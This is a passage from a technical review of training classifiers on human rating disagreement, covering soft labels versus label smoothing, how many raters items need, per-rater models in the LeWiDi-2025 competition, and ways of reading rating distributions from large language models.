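With three categories and *α* = 0.3, label smoothing gives every item with the majority label "entailment" the target 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10. Pairs whose votes split 97/3/0 and 36/34/30 both get this target, so a smoothed label contains no more information about an item than the hard label did. But smoothing requires no extra votes, and if it worked as well as training on vote shares, there would be little reason to pay for more.

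Kohli compared soft labels with five strengths of smoothing. The model was DeBERTa-v3-base, which others had already trained on NLI with hard labels. Kohli trained it further on 2,179 pairs from ChaosNLI, tested it on 467 others, and averaged the results over five random seeds. The last column is the entropy correlation, which measures whether the model is uncertain where people disagree.

| Training labels | Accuracy | KL divergence | Entropy correlation |
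|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.769 | 0.226 | 0.487 |
| Smoothed, *α* = 0.05 | 0.765 | 0.199 | 0.489 |
| Smoothed, *α* = 0.1 | 0.762 | 0.182 | 0.487 |
| Smoothed, *α* = 0.2 | 0.764 | 0.175 | 0.483 |
| Smoothed, *α* = 0.3 | 0.774 | 0.177 | 0.460 |
| Smoothed, *α* = 0.5 | 0.775 | 0.201 | 0.446 |
| Vote shares | 0.778 | 0.136 | 0.643 |

The best smoothing achieved more than half of soft labels' reduction in KL but essentially none of their gain in entropy correlation. Temperature scaling didn't close the gap. After scaling, the best smoothed model had a KL of 0.161 and an entropy correlation of 0.494, while the soft-label model's KL fell to 0.127.

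Splitting the test pairs into thirds by how much people disagreed shows where smoothing helps. The figures are KL divergences.

| Training labels | Least disagreement | Middle third | Most disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
| Smoothed, *α* = 0.3 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Smoothed, *α* = 0.5 | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| Vote shares | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

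Heavy smoothing had a lower error than soft labels on the most contested pairs, where people's votes are closest to an even split, but more than twice the error of soft labels on the clearest pairs. The three identical figures for *α* = 0.3 are a surprising coincidence, although they fit the trend between no smoothing and heavy smoothing.

Soft labels also gave a higher entropy correlation than smoothing with a larger model, RoBERTa-large (0.615 against at most 0.366). This advantage grew slightly when Kohli started from a version of DeBERTa without earlier NLI training. These results are good evidence that a model learns something about individual items from vote shares that it cannot learn from smoothing.

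### Comparisons across datasets and methods

Singh and colleagues compared soft and hard labels on three datasets. They used large pretrained models, left unchanged, to turn each text or image into a list of numbers, and trained only a small network on those numbers. They chose the training settings separately for each type of label and ran each version with ten random seeds.

| Dataset | KL, hard labels | KL, soft labels | Reduction | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, soft labels |
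|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, more contested images | 0.596 | 0.406 | 32% | 78.5% | 78.1% |
| ChaosNLI | 0.367 | 0.319 | 13% | 51.8% | 55.3% |
| POPQUORN, politeness | 0.430 | 0.361 | 16% | 52.0% | 52.0% |

The average reduction in KL over the three datasets is about 20%. The abstract gives it as 32%, which is the figure for the images alone. All three reductions were statistically significant, but accuracy changed significantly only on ChaosNLI.

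The 16% for POPQUORN probably understates the improvement, because much of both scores is likely sampling noise. With five ratings and 6.7 votes per email, the rough formula for the noise floor, (*K* − 1)/(2*n*), gives about 0.30, though it can be too high when some ratings are rare.

Entropy correlation rose by 61% on average, but it started low. On ChaosNLI, it rose from 0.130 to 0.284, still well below the 0.487 that Kohli's model reached with majority labels. Kohli's model also had a lower KL, 0.226 against 0.319 for the soft-label model of Singh and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different test pairs, but adapting the whole language model seems to matter more than the choice of labels.

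Kurniawan and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing 14 training methods on six datasets. Training on soft labels or on the individual votes did best across measures, and better than training directly on the new measures they proposed. Training on individual votes treats each vote as a separate example, which gives the same objective as soft-label training if every item has the same number of votes.

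### Drawn votes when raters are few

Two methods with the same expected objective can still produce different networks. *Same Target, Different Basins* tested this by training a network from scratch on 8,000 CIFAR-10H images and scoring it on the other 2,000. With all the votes available, drawing a new vote for each image on every pass through the data gave an average log score of 0.505, and soft labels gave 0.510, a difference well within chance. Majority labels scored 0.728. Over 200 passes, networks trained on drawn votes reached their best score about 47 passes earlier than those trained on soft labels.

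Votes need to be redrawn often. When the program kept each drawn vote for five passes before replacing it, the log score worsened from 0.503 to 0.546, and at 50 passes it reached 0.669. A network that sees the same vote repeatedly can memorise it. This also limits the theoretical result about datasets with one vote per item, because a network trained on such a dataset sees the same vote on every pass.

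The study also simulated datasets with fewer votes by sampling between 5 and 50 votes per image. The table gives the log score against the full set of votes. "Cycling" means using each sampled vote once before repeating any.

| Votes per image | Soft labels | New random vote each pass | Cycling through the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.565 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 | 0.537 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
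| 50 | 0.563 | 0.529 | 0.524 |

Training on single votes did better in every row, and so did a third version that cycled through the votes in a different order. One possible reason is that changing labels make it harder for a network to memorise the vote shares that a small sample happens to have. The advantage tended to be larger on images whose sampled shares were further from the shares among all votes, but the correlation was only 0.05 to 0.16.

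This evidence is weak. The experiment used only five random seeds, so the lowest p-value its test could produce was 1/32, or about 0.03, and no result could have been significant after correction for 12 comparisons. The soft-label score also got worse between 25 and 50 votes, by about as much as the advantage of single votes. And single votes were ahead by more than 0.03 with 50 sampled votes but by only 0.005 with the full set, which averages 51. If the advantage came from having few votes, it should have nearly disappeared by 50.

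Collins and colleagues found weak evidence of the same effect. Training on one rater's label at a time instead of the average lowered cross-entropy from 1.33 to 1.29 with the CIFAR-10H votes, but the confidence intervals overlapped. Using individual labels is easy to implement and appears to do no harm, so it is a reasonable choice when votes are few.

### How many raters each training item needs

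Kohli trained classifiers on random subsets of the 100 votes for each ChaosNLI pair to find out how many votes are worth buying. Each percentage is the improvement over majority labels with a given number of raters, as a share of the improvement from soft labels based on all 100 votes.

| Raters per item | KL divergence | Share of KL improvement | Entropy correlation | Share of correlation improvement |
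|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.232 | 0% | 0.482 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.154 | 81% | 0.569 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.149 | 85% | 0.588 | 62% |
| 10 | 0.144 | 91% | 0.608 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.140 | 94% | 0.633 | 89% |
| 50 | 0.137 | 98% | 0.648 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.135 | 100% | 0.652 | 100% |

KL levels off at about 10 raters and entropy correlation at between 20 and 50. The majority labels in the first row come from all 100 votes, so a model trained on the shares of three votes predicted the distribution better than one trained on the majority of 100. The votes in ChaosNLI cost at most five cents each. At that price, three votes on each of the 2,179 training pairs would cost about $330, ten about $1,090 and a hundred about $10,900.

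According to Kohli, the two measures differ because KL depends mainly on the share of the most popular answer, which a few votes estimate fairly well, while entropy depends on the smaller shares too. Three votes can give only three entropy values, for splits of 3/0/0, 2/1/0 and 1/1/1. About a quarter of the time, three raters would all agree on the 62/25/13 item, and it would look completely clear. Across the dataset, the correlation between the entropy of a subset of votes and the entropy of all 100 was 0.44 with three votes, 0.74 with ten and 0.85 with twenty.

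Smoothing the vote counts can partly make up for having few raters. Kohli added a third of a vote to each of the three categories before calculating the shares, which turns a 7/3/0 split among ten raters into 0.67, 0.30 and 0.03. This brought the KL with ten raters to 0.137, almost the same as with 100, but did not significantly improve entropy correlation. Unlike label smoothing, this method keeps the differences between items and has less effect as the number of votes grows.

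Kohli found a similar pattern on DICES-990, where training on votes from three raters gave 90% of the improvement in KL and 62% of the improvement in entropy correlation. The exact thresholds may not carry over to other tasks. They may also be slightly too low for a developer on a tight budget, because Kohli decided when to stop training using validation pairs with all 100 votes.

### Outputs for ordered ratings

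Soft-label training with cross-entropy also works for ratings from 1 to 5. Taking the order of the ratings into account can help when there are few votes, because a vote for 4 is some evidence that other raters would choose 5.

One way to use the order is to turn a scale with *K* points into *K* − 1 yes/no questions, each asking whether the rating is at or below *k*. If *H_k* and *P_k* are the observed and predicted cumulative shares, the cumulative cross-entropy is

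−Σ [*H_k* ln *P_k* + (1 − *H_k*) ln(1 − *P_k*)], for *k* from 1 to *K* − 1.

Each question has its own log score, so the total is lowest at the true distribution. If the network predicts the answer to each question separately, it can give "3 or lower" a smaller probability than "2 or lower", which is impossible. Calculating the cumulative shares from a single softmax output prevents this.

Another option is the squared cumulative distance, or squared earth mover's distance, which avoids the bias of the ordinary Wasserstein distance. NIMA, a 2017 Google system that predicts how people will rate photographs from 1 to 10, used this loss.

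A network can also output just two numbers, the centre and width of a bell curve, which are then used to form a truncated Gaussian. Each rating gets the area under the curve within half a point of it, and the program rescales these areas to sum to one because the curve extends beyond the ends of the scale. With a centre of 3 and a width of 1, the ratings 1 to 5 get about 6, 24, 39, 24 and 6%. Having only two numbers to learn helps when there is little data, but the curve can never have two peaks. If half the raters choose 1 and half choose 5, the best fit by KL is 20% for every rating.

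In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) compared several losses on comments that people had rated on three- or five-point scales. Comments had an average of about 4 votes each for offensiveness, 11 for hate and 5 for toxicity. The rank correlation between the variance of the predicted distribution and the variance of the actual ratings was between 0.30 and 0.45 for all four main losses: the Wasserstein distance, that distance plus a penalty for errors in the mean rating, cumulative cross-entropy, and KL, which ignores the order of the ratings. On any one dataset, the correlations for these losses differed by at most about 0.02, so using the order made little difference.

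The predicted variances clustered in the middle of the range. They were too high for comments that raters agreed on and too low for comments that divided raters most. Zhang and Çöltekin also measured polarization with an index that is 0 when nobody or everybody is at one end of the scale and 1 when half the raters are at each end. For comments with an index near 1, the models predicted only about 0.4. Zhang and Çöltekin suggest that such comments were rare in the training data, that some of the splits were noise, and that some depended on who the raters were rather than on the text.

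Noise alone would make a perfect model look this way. Suppose that for every comment, 40% of people would choose 0, 20% would choose 1 and 40% would choose 2. The true variance is then 0.8. With four raters, about 5% of comments would get four identical ratings and a variance of 0, and about 15% would get two 0s and two 2s, with a variance of 1.33. A model that correctly predicted 0.8 every time would seem to overestimate the disagreement in the first group and underestimate it in the second. The clustering is therefore weak evidence that the models fail to detect divided opinion. A fairer test would group the comments by one set of votes and score the predictions against another.

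### Accuracy and cost

Soft-label training often does little for accuracy. Peterson and colleagues found a gain of one or two percentage points, Kohli found a gain of 0.9 points that was not statistically significant, and Singh and colleagues found no gain on two of their three datasets. Small gains are unsurprising because the top answer is often the same with soft labels as with hard ones. If a product shows users only the top answer, the extra votes may not be worth buying.

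Cheaper techniques may improve accuracy more than soft labels do. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, mixup, which trains on blends of two images and of their labels, reached 88.2% accuracy, compared with 86.9% for soft labels. Its squared distance from the votes was also slightly lower (0.150 against 0.155). But its KL was worse (0.399 against 0.356), and its entropy correlation was only 0.25, against 0.39 for soft labels, so a developer who needs to know which items divide people would still choose soft labels.

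Accuracy also does not measure possible effects on fairness. In *On the Interplay between Human Label Variation and Model Fairness*, Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2026) report that training with methods that learn from disagreement made models fairer than training on majority labels, but only in some configurations.

The other objection is cost. Singh and colleagues accept that data with several raters usually costs more, but reply that it is rare mainly because the field has standardised on single labels, and that even 6.7 votes per email produced clear gains. The price varies a great deal with the task. Peterson and colleagues paid $1.50 for 200 images, less than a cent a vote, but reading a pair of sentences or a long conversation takes longer.

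Collins and colleagues tried to reduce the number of raters by asking each one for more information. Raters gave the most likely category and its probability, could add a second category, and marked any that were definitely wrong. Networks trained on responses from six such raters per image were about as good as those trained on 51 ordinary votes. But each response took about 32 seconds and a simple vote 1.8, so the six raters needed 192 seconds per image and the 51 needed 92. The method may still suit fields such as medicine, where experts are hard to recruit.

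It also measures something slightly different. If every rater is 51% sure that an image shows a cat and 49% sure that it shows a dog, they will all vote "cat". The human judgement distribution is then 100% "cat", while the average of their stated probabilities for "cat" is 51%.

A developer with a fixed budget could label more items instead of hiring more raters per item. Kohli's experiment didn't test this, because it used the same 2,179 training pairs throughout. The 6,537 votes needed for three raters per pair could instead have covered 6,537 different pairs with one vote each. The expected loss would still be lowest at the true shares, and the model would train on three times as many sentences, but it would have only one vote per pair to memorise.

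## Predicting each rater and adding up the predictions

Soft-label training uses the number of votes for each rating but ignores who cast them. A developer can instead train a model to predict how each rater would vote on an item, then combine those predictions. With *R* raters, the predicted share for rating *v* is

P(*v* | item) = (1/*R*) Σ P(*v* | item, rater *r*).

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran argue in *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) that pooling votes hides patterns a model could learn. Two comments with similar content can get opposite majority labels just because different people judged them. Suppose two strict raters and one lenient rater judge the first comment, and one strict rater and two lenient raters judge the second. If strict raters always vote "hateful" and lenient raters never do, the majority label is "hateful" for the first comment but not for the second, although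 every rater was consistent.

### Counting votes or averaging probabilities

The formula averages probabilities. Some systems instead take each rater's most likely vote and count those votes, which can remove a minority view from the predicted distribution. The table shows both methods for five raters.

| Each rater's chance of voting "yes" | Average of the probabilities | Count of the likeliest votes |
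|---|---|---|
| 30% for all five | 30% | 0% |
| 60% for all five | 60% | 100% |
| 90%, 80%, 20%, 10%, 10% | 42% | 40% |

Counting does little harm in the last row, where the model predicts each person's judgement with high confidence. In the first two rows, the model is mildly uncertain about everyone to the same degree, and counting turns this into a prediction that they will all agree.

The Manhattan distance doesn't always penalise this. If each of the five raters votes "yes" independently with a probability of 30%, the expected distance is 0.35 for averaging and 0.60 for counting. But at 10%, counting looks better, with 0.20 against 0.24 for averaging, because the distance is biased when there are few raters. A team scored on this distance may therefore gain by mixing in some hard votes, even if its probabilities are correct.

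### How a model represents a rater

Davani and colleagues give each rater a separate output layer, or head. A shared network turns the text into a list of numbers, and each head turns that list into probabilities for the ratings one rater might give. The shared network is trained on everyone's votes, but each head is trained only on its own rater's votes. With the usual 768 numbers from BERT and six possible ratings, a head has 4,614 weights. In the sarcasm dataset CSC, the average rater has 29 training votes. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* warns that many different settings of the weights could fit a rater's votes when there are few of them, and proposes learning a representation of each rater instead.

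Such a representation, called an embedding, is a list of numbers that the model combines with the text before making a prediction. All raters share one output layer, so what the model learns from one rater can help it predict another who votes similarly. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) also groups raters by how much they agree.

*LPI-RIT at LeWiDi-2025* (Sawkar, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) adapted DisCo ("Distribution from Context"), an older embedding system, for the 2025 competition. DisCo joins the item's embedding to the rater's, passes the result through two layers, and predicts three things: the rater's vote, the distribution of all raters' votes on the item, and the distribution of the rater's votes over all items. Training rewards accuracy on all three. For a new item, DisCo pairs the text with every rater in the training data and combines the predicted votes.

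A model that predicts individual raters also lets a user choose whose predictions to include. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the user assign the seats on a jury to raters with chosen characteristics. The system repeatedly fills those seats at random from matching raters and predicts each juror's decision. It then averages the predicted decisions within each jury and reports the median of those averages.

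This makes the choice of population explicit, which matters for items such as the chatbot's reply about the lynching tree, on which Black and White raters differed sharply. The technique cannot determine which mix of jurors is right. Its main result can also still hide disagreement among the jurors. If half of them rate a comment 0 and half rate it 4, the average is 2, so a user who wants the distribution must look at the jurors' separate predictions.

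A language model can represent a rater without a special layer or embedding if a developer puts the rater's past votes in the prompt. The model has to infer the rater's habits from those examples. *Bridging the Gap* (Muscato, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested prompts that didn't include any particular rater's history, including some that asked for a list of votes from unnamed raters. When the prompts included a few rated examples, the models often failed to reproduce the full range of judgements.

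### The LeWiDi-2025 results

The 2025 LeWiDi competition tested many of these methods on the same four datasets, which covered sarcasm (CSC), irony (MP), paraphrases (Par) and language inference (VEN). Teams could predict soft labels, individual votes or both. Leonardelli and colleagues supplied two simple baselines. The first made random predictions, and the second predicted the typical training distribution for every item in the soft-label task and each rater's most frequent label in the individual task.

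Thirteen teams appear on the soft-label leaderboard. The table shows the nine that described their systems. Lower scores are better, and the CSC and Par scores are in points on the rating scale.

| Team | CSC | MP | Par | VEN | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.746 | 0.422 | 1.200 | 0.449 | 1.5 |
| DeMeVa | 0.792 | 0.469 | 1.120 | 0.382 | 2.75 |
| twinhter | 0.835 | 0.447 | 0.983 | 0.233 | 3 |
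| McMaster | 0.803 | 0.439 | 1.605 | 0.638 | 4.25 |
| BoN Appetit | 0.928 | 0.466 | 1.797 | 0.356 | 4.75 |
| PromotionGo | – | 0.428 | – | – | 7 |
| Most frequent (baseline) | 1.170 | 0.518 | 3.231 | 0.595 | 7.25 |
| Uncertain (Mis)Takes | – | – | – | 0.308 | 7.5 |
| NLP-ResTeam | 1.393 | 0.551 | 3.136 | 1.000 | 8.5 |
| LPI-RIT | 1.451 | 0.540 | 3.715 | – | 8.5 |
| Random (baseline) | 1.543 | 0.687 | 3.350 | 0.676 | 9.5 |

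The overall ranking gave missing entries the random baseline's score, so teams that entered only one dataset rank low. Systems shared a rank if a statistical test found no significant difference between them. Par and VEN had only 50 test items each, which is why Opt-ICL, DeMeVa and twinhter tied for first on Par.

The next table shows the errors in predicting individual votes. For MP and VEN, the error is the share of wrong predictions. For CSC and Par, it is the average distance between the predicted and actual votes, as a fraction of the scale's length.

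| Team | CSC | MP | Par | VEN | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.156 | 0.289 | 0.119 | 0.270 | 1.5 |
| DeMeVa | 0.172 | 0.300 | 0.134 | 0.228 | 2 |
| twinhter | 0.228 | 0.319 | 0.080 | 0.124 | 3.25 |
| McMaster | 0.213 | 0.311 | 0.199 | 0.343 | 3.75 |
| Most frequent (baseline) | 0.239 | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.345 | 4.75 |
| BoN Appetit | 0.231 | 0.414 | 0.228 | 0.272 | 5 |
| NLP-ResTeam | 0.291 | 0.326 | 0.418 | 0.345 | 6.5 |
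| LPI-RIT | 0.331 | 0.324 | 0.437 | – | 7.5 |
| Random (baseline) | 0.352 | 0.499 | 0.367 | 0.497 | 8.75 |

The top three systems overall built soft labels from per-rater predictions, though twinhter made one exception. But individual votes were hard to predict when there were many raters. On MP, which had 506 raters, even Opt-ICL got 28.9% of votes wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the rater's usual answer. The twinhter system did slightly worse than that baseline on individual votes but clearly better on soft labels, so its probabilities evidently contained information about the split that its single best guesses did not.

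### What made Opt-ICL work

Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, started from the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open language model from Google. They first trained it on more than 40 datasets from outside the competition, all involving human variation or uncertainty, to make it better at learning from examples in a prompt. They then trained it on each competition dataset, putting one rater's votes in each training sequence.

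To predict a vote, they gave the model a description of the task, the rater's demographics, as many of the rater's past votes as fit in 3,000 tokens, and the new item. About 16 past votes fit on MP and 29 to 35 on the other datasets. They read the probability of each possible answer directly from the model and averaged these probabilities over the raters who had judged the item. For CSC and VEN, they submitted an equal mix of these averages and the raters' single best answers, because the mix had scored better on development data.

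Their ablations, which remove one component at a time, show which parts mattered for soft labels.

| Version | CSC | MP | Par | VEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.746 | 0.422 | 1.20 | 0.449 |
| Only one past vote in the prompt | 0.851 | 0.448 | 2.27 | 0.484 |
| No demographics | 0.751 | 0.430 | 1.17 | 0.458 |
| No training on the competition dataset | 0.963 | 0.486 | 1.15 | 0.446 |
| No training on the other 40 datasets | 0.749 | 0.450 | 1.21 | 0.418 |

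Cutting the past votes to one made the results worse on every dataset, significantly so on all but VEN. The effect was clearest on Par, where the error nearly doubled without the examples, even though the model had trained on all four raters' votes and each prompt included the rater's ID. Demographics made a significant difference only on MP, and the difference was small. Training on the competition data mattered most on CSC and MP, which have far more of it.

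The ablations don't show how much of the benefit comes from learning about a particular person, because past votes also show how people use the scale in general. Filling the prompt with a different rater's votes would separate the two effects, but Sorensen and Choi did not report that test.

Demographics seem to help more when the model has less other information about a rater. A rater's age and nationality probably predict their judgements much less well than 30 of their past votes do. *McMaster at LeWiDi-2025* (Sanghani et al., 2025) found that demographics improved smaller models fine-tuned on the competition data, although a single attribute sometimes worked better than a combination.

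Opt-ICL also takes a lot of computation, since it needs a long prompt for every combination of item and rater. Predicting the 18,693 test votes in MP took 23.5 hours on one high-end graphics processor, or about 4.5 seconds a vote. Sorensen and Choi say they had not optimised Opt-ICL for speed.

### DeMeVa and false unanimity

Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, used commercial and open language models without further training. Each prompt contained ten of a rater's past votes, either on items similar to the new one or chosen to reflect how often the rater used each label. With GPT-4o, the second method lowered the CSC distance from 0.840 to 0.792 but made almost no difference on MP. Adding the raters' written explanations lowered the distance on Par from 1.25 to 1.12.

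The models learned some raters' habits. One Par rater gave unrelated questions a 0 where the others gave negative scores. The models tended to predict 0 for that rater in these cases, and they never predicted 0 for two raters who seldom used it.

But the models often predicted unanimity where raters had disagreed. In one MP item, someone recalls coins so old that a silver rupee was a day's salary, and the reply is "How old are you?" More than half of the raters found this ironic, although nothing in the wording obviously suggests it. Ignatev and colleagues think the models may favour common sense over a range of views.

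Hard counting could also explain some of the false unanimity. Ignatev and colleagues kept only the most likely answer for each rater, so a model that gave every rater a 40% chance of seeing irony would predict that none of them did. The leaderboard results on MP are consistent with this. DeMeVa predicted individual votes better than twinhter (0.300 against 0.319), but twinhter, which averaged its probabilities, predicted soft labels better (0.447 against 0.469). The two systems used different models, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

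### twinhter and the raters' explanations

Nguyen and Dang (2025), in *twinhter at LeWiDi-2025*, got strong results from much smaller models. They treated each text-rater pair as a separate example, joined an encoding of the rater's metadata to the encoded text, and averaged the predictions. They also trained a direct version without rater metadata, so readers can compare the results of the two approaches.

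| Version | CSC | MP | Par | VEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.835 | 0.48 | 2.04 | 0.40 |
| Per rater | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.23 |

Predicting each rater halved the error on Par and nearly halved it on VEN, but made little difference on the datasets with hundreds of raters. On CSC the direct version was slightly better, and its score matches the leaderboard score. Nguyen and Dang blame missing metadata, which they had to fill in with default values.

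The large gains should be treated with caution because the model may have received raters' explanations of the votes it was predicting. On Par and VEN, raters explained each vote in a sentence, and Nguyen and Dang gave the per-rater model this explanation along with the text. They do not say whether they also did this for test items. An explanation such as "The companies are different" would help a lot in predicting a paraphrase score, but it would not be available before the rater had voted. Opt-ICL also used explanations, but only those attached to past votes.

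### Where direct methods won

Two teams did as well as the best per-rater systems on a single dataset by predicting the soft label directly. Huang, Abeynayake and Cui (2025), in *PromotionGo at LeWiDi-2025*, tied with Opt-ICL for first place on MP. They fine-tuned a multilingual model directly on Manhattan distance, the competition's measure for MP. This change alone scored 0.034 better than training on cross-entropy. They also translated each training item into nine languages and averaged five models trained on different parts of the data. In later runs, translation and averaging together reached a distance of 0.392, well below the winning 0.422 (lower is better), but this was the best of many configurations they scored on the test set.

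Training on the distance used for evaluation is a sensible way to win, but it also trains the model to exploit that distance's bias against small minorities. Some of the improvement in score may therefore not bring predictions closer to the population's true shares.

Staliūnaitė and Vlachos (*Uncertain (Mis)Takes at LeWiDi-2025*, 2025) tied with twinhter for first on VEN. They had a language model write 128 explanations for the possible labels of each pair and grouped those that implied one another. A large number of groups suggested that the pair was ambiguous. Without this measure, the distance on development data rose from 0.37 to 0.54.

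Ignatev and colleagues also tested a direct method, using a fine-tuned RoBERTa. On CSC, it scored about 0.80, almost the same as their much larger language models. On Par, which has only 400 training items, its best score was 1.56, worse than the language models' 1.12.

Per-rater modelling does not guarantee a good result either. The version of DisCo that Sawkar and colleagues submitted did worse than the most-frequent baseline on all three datasets they entered. After the deadline, they replaced rater IDs with embedded descriptions of each rater's demographics, and changed the text encoders and the training loss. The distances fell to 0.87 on CSC, 0.45 on MP and 2.21 on Par. They did not test the changes separately, but much of the gain on CSC probably came from the new encoders and loss, because the descriptions there contained only gender and age and the model could not distinguish two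 26-year-old women.

### Known raters and new ones

The competition gave per-rater systems an advantage that has little to do with predicting a population, because teams knew which raters had judged each test item. Suppose that half of all people would always call a reply ironic and half never would. A direct model that correctly predicts 50% would have an expected Manhattan distance of 0.375 from the votes of five random raters. A model that correctly predicted each of those five people's votes would score a perfect 0, but its forecast might be 60% or 80% "yes", which is a worse estimate of the population's share than 50%.

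A developer should estimate that share by averaging the predictions for a representative set of raters, instead of only the few who judged the item. If some groups are over-represented in the pool, the developer can give less weight to the predictions for their members.

Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that all the raters in the test sets had also appeared in training, so the competition did not measure prediction for new people. A separate head for each rater is useless for someone who has never voted, while a model that relies on demographics can still be used to guess that person's votes. Opt-ICL could use a new rater's first few votes without retraining, but its results don't show how well that would work. *PERSEVAL* (Lo, Casola and colleagues, 2025) proposes an evaluation framework that treats raters and users as distinct, which matters because most users of a product will never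 have rated anything.

Per-rater models also need data that link each person's votes, which raises privacy questions. MP lists each rater's age, gender, ethnicity, nationality, country of birth, country of residence, and student and employment status. A combination of so many attributes might well identify someone in a pool of 506, and the linked votes would then reveal that person's judgements on dozens of items, although Ignatev and colleagues argue that anonymisation prevents harm to individuals. Judgements of irony are fairly harmless to reveal, but the same methods apply to hate speech and political offence. Sawkar and colleagues call for more work on privacy and fairness before anyone uses such metadata in sensitive applications. A direct model needs only the number of votes for each rating, which a publisher can release without linking any vote to a person.

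## Getting rating distributions from large language models

Per-rater systems need ratings linked to individual raters, and a new task often has no ratings at all. A developer can still ask a general-purpose language model how people would rate an item. These models have learned from a large amount of human opinion, but the later training that makes them useful assistants tends to concentrate their probability on one answer. How well they predict the distribution of ratings therefore depends on how the developer asks and how the model was trained.

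### Three ways to read a distribution

For the sentence pair on which people split 62/25/13, a developer can ask the model to classify the pair and read the probability it gives to each label as its next token (a word or piece of a word). If "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction" get 0.45, 0.04 and 0.01, and other tokens get the rest, dividing by the total of 0.50 gives 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. The developer can also ask the same question many times and count the answers, or ask the model to write out what percentage of people would choose each label.

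If the model answers in one word, token probabilities and repeated sampling measure the same distribution, except that sampling adds noise. If the model reasons before it answers, the token probabilities depend on the particular reasoning it has just written, while repeated sampling averages over many lines of reasoning. The percentages a model states describe other people's judgements rather than its own.

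Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested how much the method of getting a distribution affects its accuracy. They asked models to predict how groups such as Democrats or women had answered survey questions, and how likely people were to read each of 235 books. They had the model write a sequence of 30 answers in one reply instead of sampling repeatedly. The table gives the total variation distance between predicted and actual shares, so lower is better.

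| Model | Stated percentages | Sequence of 30 answers | Token probabilities | Token probabilities, temperature scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |

The raw token probabilities of all three models scored worse than giving every answer the same probability, which would have scored 0.363. Stated percentages scored best for every model. Temperature scaling recovered most of the information in the two GPT models' token probabilities but little of it in Llama's.

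A model's token probabilities can be wrong even when the prompt gives the correct distribution. In a simpler experiment, Meister and colleagues told a model the probability that a biased coin would land heads, then asked it to simulate a flip. Its token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the figure in the prompt, but the percentages it stated and the sequences of flips it wrote were much closer.

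Meister and colleagues call the difference between the first two columns a gap between knowledge and simulation. Part of this gap may be sampling noise. Thirty random draws from the true distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average. Independent errors combine roughly as the square root of the sum of their squares, so combining this error with GPT-4's 0.229 would give about 0.256, about half of the way from 0.229 to 0.278. For Claude 3 Opus, noise would explain less than a third of the gap.

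Pavlovic and Poesio got the opposite result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, on 101 texts from each of three datasets about hate speech, abuse and offensive language. The percentages the model stated had Manhattan distances of 0.72, 0.40 and 0.71 from the human votes. Distributions built from ten answers sampled at the highest temperature were closer, at 0.25, 0.20 and 0.44. Averaged token probabilities did about as well as sampling.

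The choice of texts explains much of the conflict. In the full datasets, raters were unanimous on 69%, 86% and 42% of items, and Pavlovic and Poesio attribute the advantage of sampling mainly to these items. A model that gives the raters' answer ten times out of ten matches a unanimous vote exactly. With only two to eight raters per text, the Manhattan distance also favours forecasts that leave out small minorities. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about contested items. Its figures also don't clearly support the recommendation to sample at high temperature. Raising the temperature from almost zero to 2 improved the distance from 0.51 to 0.44 on offensive language, worsened it from 0.15 to 0.20 on abuse, and barely changed it on hate speech.

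The largest comparison is by Ni, Fan and colleagues, in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* They compared the percentages a model stated with the distribution of ten sampled answers in 120 settings, which varied the model, dataset and prompt. The stated percentages were closer to the human votes in 92.5% of settings on randomly chosen items and in 98.3% on contested items.

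This overstates the case against sampling, because the two prompts contained different questions. To get the sampled answers, Ni and colleagues asked the model which label people were most likely to choose. Counting these guesses hides minority views even if every guess is right, as it did in per-rater systems. The result doesn't show how well sampling would work if the model were asked each time how one randomly chosen rater would answer.

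Stated percentages are still the better default for items that may divide people, and later studies have adopted them. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), which compares models' predictions with survey answers, uses stated percentages because of Meister and colleagues' results. It also cites earlier work in which token probabilities were much more concentrated than the distribution of human opinion.

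Models sometimes write out invalid distributions. Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, asked the open model Qwen3-32B to write out soft labels for the four competition datasets. It nearly always produced a valid distribution for the irony and sarcasm data. On the paraphrase dataset, which has 11 possible ratings, 14% of its answers were invalid, often because the probabilities did not sum to one.

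GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 date from 2023, and Claude 3 and Llama 3 from the first half of 2024, so the exact distances are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The reason for preferring stated percentages may hold for longer, because it comes from how developers train assistants.

### Why post-training narrows the distribution

A language model first learns to predict the next token in text written by many people. The training loss is the log score, so when writers continue a sentence in different ways, the best prediction gives each continuation a probability equal to its frequency. Instruction tuning then trains the model on examples of good replies. If each prompt has only one approved reply, that reply acts like a hard label, and the loss falls as the model gives it more probability.

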